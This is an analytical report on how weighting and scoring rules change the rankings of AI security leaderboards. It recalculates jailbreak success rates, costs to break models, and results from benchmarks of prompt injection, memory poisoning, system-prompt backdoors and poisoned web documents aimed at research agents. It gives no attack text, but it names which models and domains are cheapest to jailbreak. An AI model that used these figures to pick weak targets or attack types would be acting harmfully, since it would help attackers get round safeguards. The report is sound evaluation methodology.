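The first two models tie because the test had no attacks left that could distinguish them. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the expected cost. When a search finds nothing in $n$ independent tries, the success rate is unlikely to be above about $3/n$, and that limit sets the minimum expected cost. A longer search that still found nothing would raise the bound, even though the models hadn't changed.

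FAR.AI's three-quarters rule is easy to understand, but it discards a lot of information. If a hundred attacks each worked on 70% of the chemical requests, none would count, and the model would tie with one that never failed. Yet any of those attacks would be useful to an attacker who wanted one particular answer. The rule makes more sense for an attacker who needs reliable help over many steps, such as someone trying to build a weapon.

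The headline cost also doesn't let strength in one domain offset weakness in another, because an attack has to be universal in only one domain to count. Neither search found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but this doesn't improve its headline cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information from every domain, which is hard to reconcile with the biology result. The technical report defines a universal attack as one that works throughout at least one domain, and that is the safer reading.

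A second estimate gives a separate cost for each domain. It models an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones with more tests, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. It also discounts near-duplicates.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |

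Gemini costs more to break than Grok in four domains, and both models reach the test's ceiling in biology. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reach the ceiling in every domain. So as far as the test can measure, no set of domain weights would put Grok ahead of Gemini, or either of them ahead of the top two. The true costs of breaking the models in biology could still differ above the ceiling.

Both cost rules put the four models in the same order, but the choice of rule changes which domain looks weakest. Grok's cheapest domain is chemical, at $102, by this second estimate, but cyber, at $24, by the simple average. A regulator deciding where SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, should improve its safeguards first would therefore choose a different domain depending on the rule.

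Domain weights matter more in comparisons between versions of one model. Expert search found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but it found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Someone concerned only with pandemics would consider Grok 4.5 an improvement.

But the biological results may partly reflect the judge's errors. Checked against human labels, Timm and colleagues' automated judge missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology, compared with only 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of successes at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the three-quarters test. The misses can't be entirely random, since Grok 4.3's ten jailbreaks did pass. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it appears from the table.

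Measuring security in dollars makes the result depend partly on a model's price. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, while Gemini's average cost to break was 4.8 times Grok's. The rest of the difference comes from the cost of testing, about $5,000 for Gemini and $3,700 for Grok. If SpaceXAI doubled Grok's price, the cost to break Grok would double without any change to its safeguards. At these prices, the higher cost to break would be a small obstacle for a real attacker and irrelevant to a company choosing a model to deploy.

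Unlike F5, FAR.AI published a sensitivity analysis. The team varied the size of the first screening round from 0 to 30 requests, which moved Grok's median cost across the five domains between $122 and $925 and Gemini's between $285 and $3,300. They also varied the screening threshold, the three-quarters rule (from 60% to 90%), and the strictness of the confirmation test. The ranking never changed, and in the screening tests Gemini cost 2.3 to 3.6 times as much as Grok. Requiring a higher success rate lowered the estimated cost, because confirming a higher rate takes fewer tests.

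This is decent evidence that the order of these models doesn't depend on the cost formula, but Timm and colleagues changed only one parameter at a time, which can't reveal interactions, and used the same set of attacks for every alternative. That set doesn't include agents, indirect prompt injection, or attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so these attacks are the obvious way to separate the models tied at the top. They left adaptive attacks out because of the expense.

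FAR.AI tests the whole service, including any filters around the model. Without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all the harmful requests before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's service blocked nearly all the biological and cyber requests but few of the others. Customers who use the same service are protected by its filters, but those who reach the model through another service may not be.

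FAR.AI is also more interested in the weakest model an attacker can reach than in which model a buyer should choose. If an attacker can break Grok 4.5 for $58, the money that Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards does little to stop one who is willing to switch models. On that view, the lowest number on the leaderboard matters most, and changing the weights on the others does not affect it.

### Leaving out the overall score

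F5 publishes separate CASI and ARS tables, which is a partial argument against a single security score. CalypsoAI says that the best model depends on the job, because a conversational bot and an autonomous agent need different kinds of protection, and that its leaderboards don't account for specific uses. Readers who have both scores for each model can weight them to suit a particular deployment, which they couldn't do with the average alone.

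Separate results also show where to look for weaknesses. Conley and Chang at Cisco recommend that developers publish the ASR for each family of attack strategies with every release, and that someone manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, a gap that an average would hide.

The usual objection is that buyers will combine the numbers anyway, probably by looking at whichever table comes first. F5's August commentary gives this some support, since it opened with Fable 5's first place on CASI and gave no ARS results. An organization that has thought about weights may well choose better ones than a hurried reader would. But it could present them as a worked example, next to the component scores and the crossover weights for the leading models, so that readers who prefer different weights can see whether those would change the ranking.

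Grades hide differences of half a point, which suits ratings with large errors, but they still have the sharp cut-offs of a pass/fail rule. MLCommons says that AILuminate's results carry substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the automated evaluator, and models answering the same prompt differently each time. It also warns that the benchmark covers only listed hazards and doesn't test sustained interactions.

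Publishing separate results helps only if they are complete. When two top-ten lists share only four models, readers can't make most comparisons, whatever weights they prefer. A full table would give every model's result on every attack type, the number of attempts, and the test date, and would mark any result carried over from an earlier edition. 0DIN's counts already let readers check whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Without the same information for CASI and ARS, a buyer who sees GPT-5.4 Mini rise six places in a month can't tell whether to switch models or wait for the next set of attacks.

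## Recalculating a published comparison of 15 models

Readers can combine F5's two scores for only four models, but they can do the same with Cisco's results for most of a larger group. For their May 2026 study, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total). Cisco's leaderboard uses the same single-turn and multi-turn rates, and Sambamoorthy and colleagues give each half the weight.

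By August 2026, Cisco's leaderboard listed more than 100 models, including newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. The 2026 study is therefore a poor guide to which model to buy now, but a good test of how a two-part rating behaves. The averages, crossover weights, ranks and margins of error below are recalculations from the published rates, not Cisco's own findings.

The table lists the ten models for which both rates appear in the study's text or can be inferred from it. The exact single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026).

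| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Average at 50/50 (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 14.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 21.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 45.7% |
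| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 46.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 47.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 61.2% |

The other five models have multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 13.53%. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, have single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64%. For the remaining two, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, Shvartsman quotes combined scores of 89.1 and 88.9 in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. If the leaderboard used the same data as the study, the 50/50 rule implies a single-turn rate of about 9.6% for each.

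### First place

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn ASR of all 15 models and the second-lowest multi-turn ASR. It therefore does better on both measures than 13 of the other 14 models, including the five not in the table, and no choice of weights can put any of those 13 ahead of it.

The exception is Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which has the lowest multi-turn ASR. Its ASR is 3.27 points lower than Opus 4.5's on multi-turn attacks but 31.86 points higher on single-turn attacks, so it ranks first only if single-turn attacks get less than 9.3% of the weight.

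Some of Cisco's statements suggest a weight that low. Conley and Chang write that multi-turn evaluation matters because that is where attackers operate. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang goes further, saying that single-turn scores describe scenarios attackers don't use. Taken literally, that would give single-turn attacks a weight of zero and put Nova 2 Lite first. The leaderboard that Chang helped launch, however, gives single-turn attacks half the weight.

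Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate of 7.89% means that Cisco's conversational strategies work badly on this model, not that the model is hard to break over several turns. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send any of the single-turn prompts as the first message. If a third of those prompts work on Nova 2 Lite, an attacker who is free to use both kinds of attack should succeed much more often than 7.89% of the time. This comparison is only rough, because the two sets of attacks don't pursue exactly the same goals.

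The worst-case rule fits that attacker better. It gives Opus 4.5 a score of 11.16% and Nova 2 Lite a score of 34.05%.

### Which pairs can change places

The ten models in the table make 45 pairs. In 30 of them one model dominates the other, so the order is the same under any weights. The other 15 pairs each have a crossover weight.

| Single-turn weight at the tie | Safer below that weight | Safer above that weight |
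|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | Nova 2 Lite | Opus 4.5 |
| 21.5% | Nova 2 Lite | Opus 4.6 |
| 23.6% | Nova Micro | Grok, reasoning on |
| 26.9% | Nova Lite | Grok, reasoning on |
| 34.8% | Nova 2 Lite | GPT-5.2 |
| 34.9% | Nova 2 Lite | GPT-5.4 |
| 37.1% | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| 47.6% | Nova Micro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 49.4% | Nova Lite | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 65.1% | Nova Micro | Grok, reasoning off |
| 66.9% | Nova Lite | Grok, reasoning off |
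| 77.9% | Nova 2 Lite | Grok, reasoning on |
| 80.4% | Nova 2 Lite | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 83.6% | Grok, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 90.4% | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |

Twelve of the 15 pairs that can change places include one of Amazon's three Nova models, the only models in the table that do better in conversations than on single prompts. Among the other seven models, only three of 21 pairs can change places. So the ranking's sensitivity to weights comes mostly from one developer's models, and a comparison without them would have looked more robust.

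It isn't clear why Amazon's models are different. Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers can't switch off, so a result may partly reflect the provider's filters. These filters could have affected the Nova results, but this is a guess.

Only two of the crossovers lie between 40% and 60%, and both involve Gemini 3 Pro. Eight lie between 25% and 75%. Small departures from Cisco's even split therefore change the ranking very little, but giving one attack type three times the weight of the other reorders the middle and bottom of the table. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 stay first and second among the ten from 25% to 75%.

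Moving ten percentage points of weight from multi-turn to single-turn attacks changes a model's average ASR by a tenth of the gap between its two rates. Gemini's gap is 55.25 points, so its average falls by 5.5 points. The average for Opus 4.5 falls by 0.9 points.

The 15-point review rule that Conley and Chang recommend flags eight of their 15 models. Five of the eight do worse in conversations and three (the Nova models) do worse on single prompts. Conley and Chang intend the rule as a check before deployment, but it also identifies the models whose aggregate scores depend most on the weights.

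The leaderboard's verbal grades are more sensitive to the weighting than its ranks are. At 50/50, GPT-5.4 resists 86.3% of attacks and GPT-5.2 resists 85.9%, so both are rated "Excellent". To stay above the 85% cut-off, GPT-5.4 needs a single-turn weight of at least 44% and GPT-5.2 at least 45%. At 40/60, both drop to "Good" and Gemini drops from "Fair" to "Poor", but the only change in rank is that Gemini swaps places with one other model.

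The two Grok entries are the same model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowers both rates and cuts the average by 27.5 points, from 61.2% to 33.7%. Moving the single-turn weight from 40% to 60% lowers the non-reasoning version's average by only 10.8 points. A company that already uses this model would do more for its security by checking that reasoning is on than by debating the weights.

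### Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite

With Cisco's equal weights of 50%, Gemini 3 Pro fails 45.7% of the time on average and Nova Lite 46.2%, so Gemini ranks one place higher. The two models tie at a weight of 49.4%. Changing the weight from 50% to 49% would therefore reverse their order, and there is no serious argument that 50% is right and 49% is wrong.

Gemini and Nova Lite have similar averages, but their results differ about as much as those of two models in this group could. Gemini blocks four out of five single-prompt attacks but just over a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Nova Lite blocks just over a third of single-prompt attacks but most multi-turn attacks.

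The way of combining the rates also decides this pair.

| Rule, with equal weights | Gemini 3 Pro | Nova Lite | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of resistance rates | 54.3 | 53.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Geometric mean of resistance rates | 46.7 | 50.9 | Nova Lite |
| Worst case (lowest resistance rate) | 26.7 | 36.4 | Nova Lite |
| Geometric mean of ASRs (lower is safer) | 36.4 | 42.9 | Gemini 3 Pro |

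Gemini's official lead over Nova Lite reverses if strong scores offset weak ones slightly less. The two models tie under a power mean with an exponent of about 0.89, where 1 gives the arithmetic mean and 0 the geometric mean, and lower exponents put Nova Lite ahead. If an attacker tries one attack of each type and the outcomes are independent, at least one attack succeeds 78% of the time against Gemini and 74% against Nova Lite.

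A buyer can choose between them more easily than a leaderboard's publisher can. For a customer-service bot that holds long conversations, Gemini's 73% is more worrying. A multi-turn attacker has less to exploit in a tool that handles one request at a time and keeps no history, so Gemini looks better there. Even then, an attacker could learn from each refusal and send a new request.

### Pooling, scaling and ranks

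Pooling would give Cisco's single-turn prompts 81% of the weight, just above the 80.4% at which Gemini and Nova 2 Lite tie. Gemini would then have an average ASR of 28.5% and Nova 2 Lite 29.1%. At 50/50, Nova 2 Lite's average is almost 25 points lower than Gemini's.

At the 95% weight that comes from counting conversations, GPT-5.4 would pass Opus 4.6 for second place among the ten, and Gemini would move up to fifth.

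The next table compares the ranks from several rules. Every column except the pooled one uses equal nominal weights.

| Model | Average | Pooled, 81/19 | Min-max | Geometric mean of resistance | Worst case | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4= |
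| Nova 2 Lite | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| Grok, reasoning on | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6= |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6= |
| Nova Lite | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Nova Micro | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Grok, reasoning off | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Min-max scaling the rates does not change the order of the models under equal weights. Single-turn rates span 62.72 points and multi-turn rates span 80.41, so weighting the scaled rates equally gives the same order as weighting the raw rates 56% single-turn and 44% multi-turn. No two models swap places as the single-turn weight rises from 50% to 56%.

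The ranking under equal weights on the scaled rates depends on which models are in the table. If Cisco had left out Gemini and the non-reasoning Grok, the two worst models in conversations, the multi-turn range would have shrunk to 35.58 points. Equal weights would then act like 36/64. That is below the 37.1% crossover between the two GPT models, so GPT-5.2 would have ranked above GPT-5.4.

With raw rates, the effective weights are close to the nominal ones. By the covariance measure, single-turn attacks account for about 46% of the variance in the equally weighted scores and multi-turn attacks for about 54%. Cisco's description of its rating as an even split is therefore fair for both the nominal and the effective weights. The correlation between the two rates is only about 0.17 across the ten models, so combining them doesn't count one weakness twice.

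The Borda count gives the strangest results. Gemini and the reasoning Grok tie, although Grok's average ASR is 12 percentage points lower. Opus 4.6 beats Nova 2 Lite by 14 points to 12 among the ten models, but loses by 16 to 17 when the other five are added, because all five do better than Opus 4.6 in conversations and none does better than Nova 2 Lite. With 50/50 weighting of the rates themselves, Nova 2 Lite fails more than twice as often as Opus 4.6.

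### Weights inside the two rates

Each of the two rates is itself an average, with weights separate from the 50/50 rule. Cisco's leaderboard lists 96 categories of harm for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang report that, in each category they examined, most models faced five attacks. If the design is the same throughout, each category has about 1% of the multi-turn weight. Five categories concern piracy, including separate entries for songs, films and television, and one concerns biological weapons, so piracy would count about five times as much as biological weapons.

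The choice of category weights could matter a lot, because success rates differ widely between categories. Across the 15 models, attacks about murder worked 61.33% of the time and attacks about bomb threats 3.70%. But with five attacks in a category, a model's rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and Conley and Chang rightly warn against treating that as its true rate. Anyone building a rating weighted by severity would need far more attacks in the severe categories.

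The choice of strategy matters less on average. Success rates for the five main multi-turn strategies range from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differ by at least 79 percentage points, so changing the mix of strategies could still reorder models with different weaknesses.

The single-turn rate has the same problem. Cisco's most successful single-prompt technique worked 37.5% of the time, over 14 percentage points more than the tenth most successful. Adding more prompts of the first kind would raise most models' single-turn rates, some more than others. The count of 30 stable pairs therefore holds only when the top-level weight alone changes. Also varying the weights within each part would probably reduce the count, as with the two-part version of the Environmental Performance Index.

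### Sampling error

The published order could also be wrong because each model's score has a margin of error. Conley and Chang report these margins and warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. The largest single-turn margin is 2.11 points, for Nova Lite. Multi-turn margins are larger because each model faced fewer multi-turn attacks. With 466 independent attacks, the margin is 4.5 points for the reasoning Grok and 2.9 points for Opus 4.5.

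Nova 2 Lite's lead in conversations is within this noise. About 37 of the 466 attacks on it succeeded, compared with about 52 for Opus 4.5. The difference is 3.27 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points even if every attack was independent. Opus 4.5 is therefore quite possibly as good or better on both attack types, in which case no weights should rank it below Nova 2 Lite.

The attacks probably weren't independent. Cisco's 1,456 conversations average about 97 per model, with about 4.8 attacks each. Those numbers are close to the leaderboard's 96 categories and five strategies, which suggests that each conversation covers one category and tries several strategies. If outcomes in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.9, and 466 attacks give about as much information as 161 independent ones. With that correlation, the margin of error on the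 3.27-point difference grows to 6.4 points.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme. It implies that the simple standard errors are about 41% too small, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the usual normal approximation, which Conley and Chang use, when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. Each model has 97 data points if each conversation counts as one.

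Comparing the models attack by attack would instead narrow the margins of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) warns that a single error bar per model generally isn't enough to compare two models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that comparing models question by question cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 for 40 pairs of models on general capability tests. The same gain here would shrink the margins by about a third.

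The gain might well be smaller for multi-turn attacks, because the attacker adapts to each model's replies, so the models don't see identical text. Even with the full gain, the clustered margin on Nova 2 Lite's lead would be about 4.4 points, still more than 3.27.

Three of the 15 possible reversals depend on a difference that is within the noise, even with independent attacks.

| Pair | Difference that may be chance | Margin of error |
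|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite | 3.27 points, multi-turn | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 1.18 points, multi-turn | 5.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 0.90 points, single-turn | 1.1 points |

In each case, one model may really dominate the other, so the crossover may not exist. The other 12 reversals are well outside the noise, and still outside it with a correlation of 0.5. Gemini and Nova Lite are each clearly better on one attack type, but the data can't precisely locate the weighting at which they tie. The 95% interval for their crossover runs from about 46% to 53% with independent attacks and from about 44% to 55% with clustered ones. Both intervals include Cisco's 50%.

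Sampling error can also make a ranking wrong when no choice of weights would reverse it. Nova Lite does better than Nova Micro on both single prompts and conversations, but only by 1.30 and 1.98 points, and both differences are within sampling error.

This matters most at the top of the ranking. Opus 4.5 dominates Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but at a 50/50 weighting it leads each of them by at most 1.9 points, and the margins of error exceed 2.1 points even if the attacks are independent. Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, reported the order on the leaderboard's first day as Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. With samples of this size, repeating the test could easily have produced a different order.

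One of Conley and Chang's recommendations also has this problem. They suggest holding back a new release if its failure rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful kinds of single-turn prompt. They chose 3 points because it exceeds the 2.11-point margin, but that margin is for all 2,006 prompts. The leaderboard lists 55 kinds of prompt, so if they are about equally common, each model faced roughly 36 of each. A rate of 37.5% from 36 prompts has a margin of about 16 points. A company that followed the rule with samples of that size would hold back many releases because of chance.

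### Weight uncertainty compared with sampling error

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use pairwise tests to give each model a range of possible ranks. They count how many rivals are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, and the model could hold any rank in between. In simulations where some models were equally good, this method covered the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for the common shortcut of resampling the data and recording the ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also recommends intervals for ranks over intervals for scores, because leaderboard readers compare ranks.

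The two middle columns of the next table show results when only the single-turn weight varies, without accounting for sampling error. The last column shows results from a simplified version of their method, which uses unpaired tests on the 50/50 averages and assumes a correlation of 0.5 within conversations. All ranks are among the ten models.

| Model | Rank at 50/50 | Weight from 40% to 60% | Weight from 25% to 75% | Sampling error at 50/50 |
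|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 3–5 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 5 | 5 | 3–5 | 5 |
| Grok, reasoning on | 6 | 6 | 6–7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| Nova Lite | 8 | 7–8 | 6–9 | 7–9 |
| Nova Micro | 9 | 8–9 | 8–10 | 7–9 |
| Grok, reasoning off | 10 | 10 | 8–10 | 10 |

Sampling error mostly affects the ranks of the top four models, whose rates are low and close together, while the weights mostly affect models with very uneven rates. Sampling error casts little doubt on Nova 2 Lite's fifth place, for example, but the model moves up to third if single-turn attacks get a quarter of the weight. The ranks of Gemini, Nova Lite and Nova Micro are uncertain for both reasons.

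Sampling error leaves more pairs in doubt than modest disagreements about weights do. Moving the single-turn weight between 40% and 60% can reverse two of the 45 pairs, and both are already within sampling error at 50/50. Sampling error leaves four pairs unresolved if attacks are independent and seven if they are clustered. Moving the weight between 25% and 75% can reverse eight pairs, more than sampling error leaves unresolved in either case.

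Clustering had a similar effect in Kotawala's results for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbors were too close to separate when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six were too close when the analysis grouped them by subject. In Cisco's ten, the equivalent numbers are three and five. (Kotawala's standard is stricter, because it also requires an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size.)

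*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the same comparison between weights and noise for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. It varied the weight given to each software project and estimated the sampling error. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, five had a stable order, one depended on the weights, and for 39 there wasn't enough data to tell. The order of Cisco's ten models looks far more stable, largely because their average ASRs run from 6.7% to 61.2%, while the models in a top ten are usually much closer together. Opus 4.5 and the five models missing from the table all have multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, and the differences in all 15 pairs among those six are within the noise.

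More testing would help with some of these pairs. Shrinking the margin of error on Nova 2 Lite's lead over Opus 4.5 to the size of the lead would take about 1,800 multi-turn attacks per model, nearly four times as many as Cisco ran, if the observed rates are right and the correlation is 0.5. Doing the same for Gemini's half-point lead over Nova Lite at 50/50 weighting would take about 38 times as much single-turn and multi-turn data, even if the attacks were independent. With that much data, a buyer who gives single-turn attacks 45% of the weight would still prefer Nova Lite.

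## Experiments: what happened when AI security benchmarks varied their own weights

Few teams that build AI security benchmarks have recomputed their own scores under other weights. FAR.AI varied its cost formula and found no change in the order of four models. Most of the other tests from 2026, with the exception of a benchmark for drones, cover only one system or one attack, so they can't show whether different weights would change a ranking of models.

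### Drone controllers under four sets of weights

*α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested language models that control simulated drones while an attacker tampers with sensors, communications or instructions. Each model faced the same 100 missions and received three scores from 0 to 1. The security score is high if the model quickly raises an alarm and correctly names the underlying weakness. The resilience score is high if the model soon makes the drone do something safe, such as land or hover. The trust score starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 each time the model calls a tool that isn't available or gives an unsafe command.

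The default weights are 0.35 for security, 0.35 for resilience and 0.30 for trust. Ferrag and colleagues recomputed the totals with weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2 (favoring security), 0.3/0.5/0.2 (favoring resilience) and 0.3/0.3/0.4 (favoring trust). They describe the rankings as largely stable. The ranks below follow from their totals for 22 models and cover the top models and those that moved most.

| Model | Default | More security | More resilience | More trust |
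|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1= |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 5 | 11 | 1= |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 9 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 17 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 18 | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 13 | 17 | 19 |

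"Largely stable" is a generous description of these results. Under the security-heavy weights, the average model moves 2.8 places and 36 of the 231 pairs change order. Countries moved about as far in the first audit of the Technology Achievement Index, but that audit varied five choices at once, while Ferrag and colleagues only moved 15 percentage points of weight. The rank correlation between the default and security-heavy lists is 0.83, but it falls to 0.74 without the bottom three models, which never move.

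Granite 4.0 Micro has the highest security score of any model (0.616) and climbs six places when security gets half the weight. Its resilience score is zero because it never put the drone into a safe state. It is therefore a counterexample to Ferrag and colleagues' claim that reweighting mostly reorders strong models and doesn't raise the rank of models that fail on one dimension.

First place is especially sensitive to the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads GPT-5.2 Chat by 0.018 at the default weights, but raising security's weight from 35% to 39% and reducing the other two components' weights proportionally closes that gap.

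The three components are nearly independent across the 22 models, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.02, so reweighting can reverse the order of most pairs. One model dominates the other in only 37 of the 231 pairs (16%), and 31 of those 37 involve one of the bottom three models. Among Cisco's ten models, one model dominated the other in two thirds of the pairs.

Resilience scores range from 0 to 0.87, but security scores range only from 0.11 to 0.62. As a result, although the two have equal nominal weights in the default total, resilience has an effective weight of 54% by the covariance measure and security has 16%. The security-heavy alternative raises security's nominal weight by 15 percentage points but its effective weight by about 31. That is probably why it moves models further than the other two alternatives, which shift the average model by 2.1 and 1.7 places.

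All four versions are weighted sums. Combining each model's three scores with a geometric mean instead, while keeping the default weights, would change the leader. GPT-5.2 Chat would come first with 0.54, Gemini 2.5 Flash would come second with 0.52, and Granite would score zero.

With fewer than 100 usable missions per model, the margin of error on the difference between the top two models is about 0.07, or four times the difference, though comparing them mission by mission might shrink it. Nine models also have different default totals in the main leaderboard and in the weight comparison. Phi-4 ranks twelfth in the leaderboard, with 0.442, but fifth in the weight comparison, with 0.526. The weight comparison agrees with the published component scores, so the errors are probably in the leaderboard. Phi-4's seven-place gap is as large as any change in rank caused by the alternative weights.

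### An equal average that mostly reflects one attack type

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested attacks on agents that write and run code, using seven combinations of a model and an agent program. It averaged the attack success rates for four attack types equally: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning (which plants a false conversation history), and a backdoor hidden in the system prompt. The two combinations with the lowest averages were as follows.

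| Model and agent program | Memory poisoning | Indirect injection | Direct injection | Backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, OpenInterpreter | 63.6% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, OpenCodeInterpreter | 67.5% | 79.1% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 49.3% |

The order reverses if the weight on backdoors rises from 25% to more than 31% and the other three types share the rest equally. To plant such a backdoor, an attacker must be able to edit the system prompt. A company that worries about insiders could easily set the weight above 31%, while one that protects its prompts well might reasonably set it to zero, which would put GPT-5-mini ahead by 6 points.

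The backdoor rates run from 0% to 59.3% across the seven combinations, a much wider range than the other rates, and their effective weight in the average is 64%. Indirect prompt injection counts for a quarter of the formula, but its effective weight is about −2% because combinations that resist it better don't tend to have better averages. A reader who cares mainly about indirect injection would learn almost nothing from the overall ranking.

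The weights can also change which agent program looks safer. Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, and OpenCodeInterpreter had the lower (safer) average. It was 20 points better against memory poisoning but almost 10 points worse against backdoors, so OpenInterpreter would look safer if backdoors had more than about 45% of the weight.

### Weighting the claims in a poisoned report

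*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web and write long reports. The attacker plants documents that promote a false story. A language model then sorts 30 claims from each report into five types, weighted 4 for factual claims, 5 for recommendations, 6 for evaluations, 7 for causal claims, and 8 for framing claims, which shape how a reader sees the whole topic. The final score, PRISM, is the weighted share of claims that repeat the planted story. Pan and colleagues call the weights a design choice, and they compared them with five alternatives.

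| Alternative | How claims count |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | Every claim equally |
| Macro-average | Every type equally, however many claims it has |
| Exponential | 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in the same order of types |
| Logarithmic | Framing 1.37 times as much as factual, instead of twice |
| Inverse frequency | More for types that the attack rarely reaches |

All six versions agreed that the damage grows with the number of planted documents, and none reversed the reported effect of longer research. But Pan and colleagues were comparing attack conditions, not models, and the comparison of one planted document with five could hardly have come out differently. Averaged over five topic categories, the infected share rose for every type of claim:

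| Type of claim | One document | Five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 12.8% | 28.5% |
| Recommendation | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Evaluation | 7.9% | 22.2% |
| Causal | 24.1% | 29.5% |
| Framing | 9.7% | 31.7% |

Since five documents did more damage than one on every type, the agreement among the six versions says little about whether the weights matter.

The same data allowed a harder test. Pan and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, and with two simplified versions of their own, B1 and B2. The last two columns below apply two of their alternative weightings to the published rates for each claim type, assuming equal numbers of claims of each type.

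| Attack | PRISM | Every type equal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 38.5 | 37.5 | 44.0 |
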